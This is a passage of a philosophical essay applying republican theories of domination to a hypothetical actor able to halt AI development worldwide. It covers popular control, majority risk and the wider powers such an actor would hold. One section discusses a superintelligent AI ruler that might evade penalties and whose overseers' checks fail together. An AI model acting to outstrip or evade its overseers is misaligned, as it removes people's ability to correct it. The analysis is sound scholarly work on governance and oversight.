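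Individuals could vote directly instead of through their governments, but philosophers disagree about when people are entitled to a say across borders. Lefkowitz, in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, agrees with Tom Christiano that people do not need a global democracy merely because international decisions affect their interests. Lefkowitz's fundamental reason is based on how far people in different countries currently depend on one another, so it could weaken as the world changes. A halting actor would make AI research in every country depend on the decisions of one body, which would strengthen the case for worldwide control of that body, whether or not a world parliament should decide other matters.

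### The people as a master

Simpson argues that if the world's people had enough power to hold the actor to their instructions, they would also have enough power to dominate any individual, which would make republican freedom impossible.

The argument begins with powers that people have only together. Holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. None of them could reach him alone, but they could by forming a human chain. Simpson thinks they can save him even though they have not yet linked arms. A people's power to resist its government is similar, since nobody can carry out a revolution alone.

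Simpson then offers a test for such powers. Suppose that some people who could coordinate each wanted to interfere with someone by acting together, while everything else, including what everyone else wants, stayed the same. If the group would succeed, it has the power to interfere. By this test the people have power over their government, as republicans need them to. But they also have power over any individual, since nobody could resist all of her neighbours at once. Only their goodwill protects her, and Pettit does not count goodwill as a check. If republicans reject the test, they can no longer say that the people control the state, which means that the state dominates everyone.

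In one of Simpson's cases, a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Other villagers might once have killed him for it. Now they all reject caste, and he draws his water without a thought. Simpson argues that Pettit must still call him unfree, because only the villagers' convictions have changed.

Kolodny makes a similar argument, asking how any power could check the state without also dominating the citizens. According to Pettit, Kolodny adds that the people checking the state can harm someone without acting against her, because if they stop checking, the state will harm her. This is perhaps the more worrying version for an AI laboratory. If only public vigilance protected the laboratory from improper halts, the public could destroy it by ceasing to pay attention.

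### A team with a few plans

Lovett and Pettit accept much of Simpson's reasoning, but deny that people jointly have a power whenever they would succeed if they tried together. They describe a woman who jogs through a city park every evening. Any two people living nearby could overpower her, though none could do it alone. Suppose that two of them, B and C, would each like to attack her and would welcome help. They still cannot do so unless each knows that the other is willing, each knows that the other knows this, and both know of a suitable plan, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out whether a neighbour is willing is risky, because most would be appalled by the suggestion.

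Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if it already has this shared awareness and a plan, and lacks at most the wish to act. They hold that only capable teams can dominate people. In a café in the segregated South, the white customers all know that if one of them orders a black man to leave, the rest will support the order. They therefore dominate him even if they let him stay.

In a healthy democracy the people can act as a capable team against a government that breaks the constitution. Protesters can expect support, civic groups know how to organise, and people remember from earlier protests what to do. The same habits would turn the public against anyone who tried to raise a mob against a harmless person. This also suggests an answer to Simpson's case of the well. A villager who went back to hating Dalits would find nobody to join him, so the others' convictions are an external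 obstacle to him, even though they are not an obstacle to the village as a whole.

In 2026 Pettit put the reply in terms of plans. A local council can work out a response to almost any public danger, whereas the lifeguards it hires have ready-made plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a rip current. Pettit compares the people to the lifeguards. The people have plans for electing and challenging those in power, and perhaps for amending the constitution, but no plan for picking on an individual. In an example he borrows from Lovett, drivers who follow the rules of the road can act together to avoid collisions but not to attack cyclists. He argues that the people also have no plan for jointly abandoning the rules, and he gives the same answer to Kolodny's suggestion that they could simply stop checking the state.

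The reply helps with the original difficulty about halts. People might have plans to resist any breach of the halting rules and to change the limit after a year's notice, but no plan to lift the halt at once. They would then control the actor without being able to end the halt on a whim. Published rules would be valuable here even on Pettit's account, because if everyone can see what counts as a breach, each person can expect others to respond to the same events.

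But a team with only a few plans can still dominate people if one of those plans leaves it too much choice. Pettit says lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A worldwide public that could vote on which laboratories were fit to train AI models would dominate the laboratories in the same way.

Kolodny has also objected that people's ignorance of one another's wishes is hardly an external constraint, and that people will probably discover a power they do not know they have. Pettit considers the first point irrelevant. He accepts the second, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. This is a large concession. An unpopular AI company that is safe only because its enemies do not know how numerous they are could lose that safety after one well-publicised opinion poll.

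Pettit's answer about abandoning a check is also less convincing for citizens than for drivers, because citizens can stop protesting without a plan, just by staying at home. If everybody knew that nobody would object to an improper halt of one hated company, the actor could safely order it. Pettit could fairly say that the actor, not the public, was then the company's master, but the company could still be improperly halted. His reply shows that popular control need not create a new master, but not that it will protect people whom the public dislikes.

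### Resistance when nobody can stop the actor

Both versions of the reply assume that the people could resist a state that went rogue. Lovett and Pettit admit that this may not be true in democracies where the authorities intimidate protesters or where citizens are indifferent to abuses. Sole capacity creates a more basic problem, because the people lack the strength to resist. B and C could overpower the jogger if they coordinated, but the world's people could not stop the halting actor even if they all wanted to, knew that the others wanted to and had agreed on a plan. Simpson's fear of an overmighty people does not arise here, but only because the people have no control over the actor.

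The people subject to a halt do not control it merely because they could acquire control. Pettit thinks that a people can sometimes use its democratic plans outside the existing constitution to bring in a new one, as happened in the United States in 1787. However, he describes this as a power that people might come to have, not one they already have, because he wants to deny that it makes them a dominating force. To be consistent, he must also deny that the mere possibility of organising makes them a check on the halting actor.

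The prospects are better if sole capacity means only that nobody else can halt AI development, because people could then still obstruct the actor. It would presumably need electricity, supplies and staff. If it were a company, it would also need customers, who could boycott it. Lovett and Pettit use a consumer boycott as an example of people acting as a team without forming an organisation. But a worldwide public would find it harder to meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions than the citizens of one country would. It has fewer shared institutions and fewer memories of successful protest, and some governments would punish people for taking part. Citizens whose government goes wrong can sometimes get help from abroad, but a worldwide public would have no outsiders to turn to because everyone on earth would be subject to the halting actor.

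Resistance that keeps the actor under control will also make a halt somewhat less secure. A crowd that had learned to surround the actor's command centre after an improper halt could do the same after a proper one that it disliked. Pettit might reply that the crowd would plan to resist only when the actor broke its rules. In practice, people would act on whether they believed the actor had broken them, and a company with a billion users would have a strong incentive to persuade them that it had.

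### Domination by democratic law

Suppose people overcame these obstacles and shared control of the halting rules equally. In *Domination and democratic legislation*, Ingham and Lovett (2022) conclude, as Lovett does in his book of that year, that even democratic lawmaking creates a new site of domination. They still defend democracy, and prove in a simple formal model that democratic procedures minimise citizens' domination under the requirement that everyone be equally free.

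A toy calculation, which is not their model, shows how both claims could be true. Three laboratories are subject to the same halting rules. Each independently has a one in ten chance of wanting a rule that would ruin a given competitor. If one laboratory makes the rules alone, it faces no risk and each of the others faces a risk of 10 per cent. If a lottery decides which laboratory makes the rules, each faces a risk of ⅔ × 0.1, or about 6.7 per cent. Under majority rule, two laboratories would have to turn against the third, so each faces a risk of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Majority rule is much the better of the two equal arrangements, but some risk remains, and it rises towards 10 per cent if the two weaker laboratories tend to turn against the leader at the same time. Requiring unanimity would remove this risk, but it would also let any one laboratory block a stricter limit needed for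 safety.

For republicans, these figures matter mainly because they indicate how many parties would have to turn hostile. Pettit would deny that any domination has to remain, but for AI developers, Ingham and Lovett seem to have the better case. A majority with the power to lower the limit could use a general rule to end a laboratory's whole line of research, and the laboratory could not prevent this with its own votes.

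Their view also implies that the more easily the people can revise the limit, the more exposed each laboratory is to the majority. A year's notice would protect laboratories from sudden hostility, much as it would protect the halt from a sudden wish to lift it.

### Checks that fail together

People can control an actor only if they can tell when it has gone wrong. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost considers a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Humans would have the right to override it and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes it would at least try to do its job.

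Overseers normally have several independent ways to hold an institution to account. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, its officials still have to answer to legislators who can see whether inflation is on target, and politicians can appoint new leaders. Rost argues that these checks would fail together if a ruler's abilities far exceeded those of its overseers. The overseers could not follow its reasons or judge its answers, and it might be able to evade any penalty. If three checks each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail only one time in a thousand, but if they depended on the same ability, all three could fail as often as one time in ten. A formal right of override would not help people who could not use it in practice. Rost concludes that republicans would need new theory to say what contesting such a ruler could mean.

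A human halting actor differs from this case because its advantage is in force, not understanding. Laboratory directors could follow its reasoning and might prove that a halt was improper, but they could not do anything about it. Clear rules would also reduce the need to understand the actor, because a court can compare the size of a training run with a published limit without knowing how the actor thinks.

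But one of Rost's points applies to any halting actor, however ordinary its staff. A ruler's interventions can change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without them. If the actor halts a project because it might cause a catastrophe, people may never learn whether the project would have caused one, since the surest way to find out is to let it continue. So even if people give the actor instructions in advance, they may learn very little from experience about whether to change those instructions.

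An actor that kept advanced AI for itself while halting everyone else's development might eventually come close to the case Rost describes. Its staff would still be human, but they would increasingly rely on advice from systems that nobody outside could match. The public might keep the right to lift the halt, and even the strength to enforce it, but it would have to ask the actor whether lifting the halt was safe.

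## Does the objection weaken if the power reaches only AI development?

People subject to an actor that can halt AI development seem to have a smaller grievance than a slave or a colonist. A master decides where a slave lives, what work he does and whom he may marry. The actor's defining power covers only AI development, and very few people will ever train an advanced model. A defender could add that nobody needs to train one to live a good life, just as nobody needs to own a power station. If that is right, the actor may dominate a few choices without making anyone an unfree person.

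### Choices and persons

In the 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes dominating a choice from dominating a person. He thinks dominating a choice may always be bad to some extent, but is clearly objectionable only when it amounts to dominating a person. This happens when the choice is one of that person's basic liberties. Basic liberties are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society and that everyone can exercise at once. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time would dominate her as a person, because speech is a basic liberty.

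Pettit has two reasons for putting free persons before free choices. First, free choices are hard to add up. The 2024 chapter lists five ways power over a single choice can vary, including how heavy a penalty the powerful party could impose and how much it would risk by doing so. Second, the totals would differ from person to person, whereas republicans have traditionally thought of a free person as equally free with others. Pettit therefore treats freedom as a status, rather like citizenship, which people share if they have the same adequate set of choices and the same adequate protection in making them, so a rich person and a poor one can both have it.

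In *Freedom in the Well-ordered Republic* (2025), Pettit praises Lovett's account of republicanism but objects that it "focuses too exclusively on freedom as a property of choices". Lovett replies in *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) that the language of choice is better for most purposes other than rhetoric. They are not far apart, since in 2019 they jointly wrote that the absence of domination is good "at least in the sphere of the basic liberties". But their terms lead us to different questions about a laboratory director. In Lovett's terms, she lacks freedom in one choice, and we can ask how much that choice matters. In Pettit's terms, we ask whether she can deal with the actor's leaders without reason to fear or defer to them. She may well have such a reason if her whole career depends on that one choice.

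### Cheap domination

Republicans need a way to separate important choices from trivial ones, or they will find domination everywhere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone who can take the last seat in a café has uncontrolled power over the next customer's choices. McCammon calls this the problem of cheap domination. *Micro-domination* (Lazar 2021) retells two of the standard examples. In McCammon's, your neighbour owns the only swimming pool for a hundred miles, and you stay on good terms with him so he will let you use it. McCammon argues that the neighbour dominates you by Lovett's 2010 definition, since no rules constrain him and you would hate to lose the pool. In Cécile Laborde's, a man is so in love with his tennis instructor that he would do anything she asked.

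Limiting the concern to important choices deals with both cases, because nobody needs a neighbour's pool or an instructor's affection to live as an equal citizen. Tom O'Shea similarly distinguishes the power to deny people what they need from the power to deny them what they merely want. A defender of the halting actor would like to count large training runs, like the pool, as something people want but do not need.

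Lazar accepts that some domination matters more than the rest, but argues that such limits can miss serious cases. In an example from O'Shea, psychiatric nurses decide when a patient may use the phone and whom the patient may spend time with. Each decision is minor, but together they are stifling, a pattern Lazar calls micro-domination. Someone who reviewed the nurses' powers one at a time might approve them all, so Lazar recommends looking at the whole relationship over time. Lazar also distrusts the feeling that a familiar kind of power is obviously harmless, because earlier republicans saw nothing wrong with how their own society treated slaves, even while complaining that rulers treated citizens like slaves.

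### Is training a model a basic liberty?

Few people train advanced models, but that does not settle whether the objection weakens. Pettit says a society need only list its most general liberties, because more specific ones follow from them. The freedom to communicate includes the freedom to send any particular message, however few people want to send it. The freedom to train a model might likewise follow from the freedom to own and trade or the freedom to choose an occupation, both of which are on Pettit's list. The expense of training does not rule this out, since Pettit thinks people can be equally free to travel even if only some can afford a private aeroplane. The activity also need not be central to most people's lives, since Pettit's example of the overpowerful lifeguards concerned only swimming.

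The actor's defender can argue more strongly from the requirement that everyone be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time. This requirement rules out, for example, a basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. Suppose that each training run of a certain kind has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If a thousand laboratories each did one such run, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Doing such a run could not be a basic liberty, because people could not all do it without endangering one another's other liberties.

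Most training runs are not like that. Pettit thinks a society should protect all the choices that everyone could make and enjoy together, which presumably include harmless training runs. The defence therefore works best for the runs that the actor has good reason to stop. But the actor's power covers every AI project, including a harmless one at a university. Effective rules could stop the actor from halting harmless runs, but somebody would have to decide which runs were harmless. If the actor decided this alone, it would be deciding how far other people's liberties extended, whereas Pettit gives the task of specifying basic liberties to a society's laws, norms and courts.

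Much also depends on whether people have a substitute. Pettit counts writing to a newspaper by letter and by email as separate options only if the difference matters to the writer or is conventionally taken to matter. Similarly, a laboratory that has to use a small model instead of a large one may have lost very little. But if only the large model could help its researchers understand a disease, they have lost the option they cared about.

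The answer may also change over time. According to Pettit, the basic liberties depend on technology and culture, so a citizen of ancient Rome would have expected different liberties than a citizen would today. If AI became as necessary for ordinary work as reading is now, access to it might become a basic liberty. The actor's power would then be more objectionable, even if its equipment and rules had stayed the same.

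### What it takes to halt AI everywhere

The defence so far depends on the assumption that the power to halt AI development can't be used for anything else. We can test this assumption with Pettit's distinction between a power that an agent already has, which can dominate people, and one that it might only come to have. If the actor with the power to halt AI would need ten years to build a worldwide surveillance system, it does not yet dominate people with respect to their private correspondence. If it already has the system and can read whatever it likes, it does dominate them, even if it only ever looks for training code.

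To stop small projects as well as large ones, an actor must be able to find them. It would need to know what people were running on their computers, and probably who was buying chips and hiring researchers. Software that can recognise a training run on a university network could presumably be adapted to recognise a petition. A weapon that can disable a data centre can also disable a television station. The plan that Critch criticised included automated media campaigns against competitors, which could also mislead the public. Of all these means, superior AI may have the widest range of other uses.

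The halting rules may cover more than training. The draft treaty from MIRI's governance team would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. An actor enforcing such a rule could stop someone from publishing an algorithm or taking a research job. It might also want to stop experts from moving to places its inspectors could not easily reach. These restrictions would affect speech, occupation and movement, all of which are on Pettit's list of basic liberties.

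Pettit does not count a power that its holder is unaware of. If nobody at the halting actor had realised that its system for tracking chips could also track people, the actor would not yet dominate them in that way. This exception offers little reassurance, because somebody on the staff would probably notice.

A power that reaches only AI development is even harder to imagine if sole capacity is read strictly. On that reading, nobody can stop the actor from halting AI development, even if governments send armies to seize its control room or try to build chip factories beyond its reach. An actor that could defeat all these efforts would also have a great deal of power over other things.

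### People who depend on AI

People who will never train a model may still rely on what laboratories produce. An AI system that needs regular retraining might plan a patient's treatment, and a translator might earn her living using another. If development were halted, both systems would keep running but slowly go out of date.

Pettit distinguishes losing the capacity to make a choice from being under someone's control. Illness and poverty take choices away without anyone dominating the person who loses them. He gives the example of a new technology that makes people's hard-earned skills redundant. He thinks the state should help these people, partly so that others cannot exploit their need. A translator who lost income as a side effect of a halt might seem to be in the same position, with a claim to compensation but no complaint of being dominated.

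But the actor could cause that loss deliberately. It could halt the retraining of the patient's system to pressure her government, or let patients' groups know that their systems would be safer from a halt if they stopped criticising the actor. The objection holds even if the actor has never thought about these patients. O'Shea's distinction suggests that the patient has a stronger complaint than a hobbyist, because she needs the system and the hobbyist only wants one. Lovett's 2010 account suggests the same, since people are more dependent on a relationship the more they would lose by leaving it. If she could switch to an equally good treatment that did not involve AI, the actor would have little power over her.

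For most people the effects would be smaller and more scattered, which raises Lazar's worry about small powers. Republicans often rely on procedures that work like fire alarms, in which the victim of a bad decision complains to a court or tribunal. A laboratory with a billion dollars at stake would certainly complain about an improper halt, but millions of people who each got a slightly worse medical test or a slightly slower tool at work probably would not, even though their combined loss might be larger. Lazar favours making institutions more democratic, so that people do not have to contest each small decision. Doing this to the actor that holds the power to halt would bring it closer to what Pettit requires.

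### Choosing not to halt

The actor also has power over the people it could protect. Suppose it learns that a laboratory's next model would probably help someone start an epidemic, and it lets the training continue because the actor's leaders dislike the country most at risk. Under sole capacity, nobody else can stop the project. The people of that country have a very serious complaint, but it is not obviously one of domination.

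An actor that stands by does not interfere in Pettit's sense, because it does not remove, replace or misrepresent any option, or threaten to. If anyone interferes with the victims, it is whoever releases the disease. Similarly, Pettit says that a state does not straightforwardly dominate foreigners by refusing them entry, although there may be other republican grounds for requiring it to admit some of them. He also thinks people can have a complaint of injustice against a bystander who could put things right, even if nobody is to blame. On this reasoning, the endangered country has a complaint against the actor as a bystander.

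Often, though, the actor would be more than a bystander. If it gained its sole power by dismantling other people's means of stopping dangerous projects, it took away their option of protecting themselves. If it publishes a promise to halt every training run above a limit without intending to keep it, it misleads people who might otherwise have stockpiled vaccines. Pettit's definition covers both actions.

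The actor could also trade its protection for favors, for example by telling a government that it will stop a dangerous project in return for support in a vote. Pettit holds that a reward people can turn down merely adds an option, while a penalty replaces an option with a worse one. If the government had no prior assurance of protection, the proposal looks like a reward. If the published rules already guaranteed a halt, the same proposal is a threat to withhold that protection, which attaches a penalty to voting against the actor's wishes. Publishing the rules would therefore make this pressure easier to identify as interference.

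Some other definitions would count even a pure failure to protect as domination. O'Shea treats the capacity to deny people what they need as domination, and people surely need protection from an epidemic. If McCammon is right that Lovett's 2010 definition covers the owner of the pool, that definition also seems to cover an actor that can withhold its help as it pleases. McCammon meant the pool as an objection to Lovett, but calling this power domination is much more plausible when people need the help to survive.

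A rule that lets the actor halt only training runs above a limit doesn't protect the people those runs might endanger, because the actor can still let any run continue. They need a rule that requires the actor to halt every run above the limit. Lovett could accept such a duty if it were effectively enforced and everyone knew about it, while Pettit would want the endangered people to share control of it. The duty would be harder to enforce than a ban on improper halts, because an outside body with a second key could block a halt but couldn't make an unwilling actor halt a run.

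### A narrow tool and general superiority

Two actors could publish the same rules but hold different powers. One can stop very large training runs, through a switch built into the chips they require, and can do nothing else. The other has AI and armed forces so far ahead of everyone else's that it can do more or less what it likes, and its rules cover only when it will use them against AI projects. Neither Pettit nor Lovett has compared such actors, so the verdicts have to come from their definitions.

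Lazar notes that domination is greater when it extends to a wider range of choices. A landlord who can evict a tenant only for not paying rent has less power over her than one who can also evict her for reading the wrong books. The actor with the narrow tool is like the first landlord. On Pettit's account, the actor still dominates the laboratories' choice about large runs if they have no share in controlling it. But if all those runs are dangerous, and nobody's health or livelihood depends on them, the choice is probably not a basic liberty and the domination is of the least serious kind. On Lovett's 2010 account, there is no domination if effective, commonly known rules constrain how the actor uses the tool. On his later account, there is still a little domination in the power to revise those rules.

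Without effective rules, an actor who can halt only AI development still has arbitrary power over the laboratories under Lovett's definition, whether or not training AI is a basic liberty. Pettit agrees that this power dominates a choice, but may not think that it dominates any person. Pettit usually demands more of the powerful than Lovett does, but here he could object less.

Every verdict is worse for an actor with general superiority. On Pettit's account, such an actor dominates everyone as a person, because it could interfere with their speech, work and movement even if it only ever halted AI projects. It also has what McCammon calls impositional power, meaning it can make the consequences of refusal so severe that people will go along with almost anything. An actor that can only halt AI development has no comparable power. A director might give up a good deal to save a training run,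 but she would refuse to do many things for it.

The second actor also dominates under Lovett's account, even if an outside body perfectly enforces its halting rules, because those rules govern only what it does to AI projects. If it wanted to close a newspaper, no rule would prevent it, so its power over newspapers would still be arbitrary. To satisfy Lovett, the rules would have to cover everything the actor could do with its superiority, so they would resemble a constitution more than an AI policy.

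If a laboratory director gave up AI altogether, an actor that can only halt AI development could do nothing to her, but one with wider powers could still empty her bank account or keep her from leaving the country.
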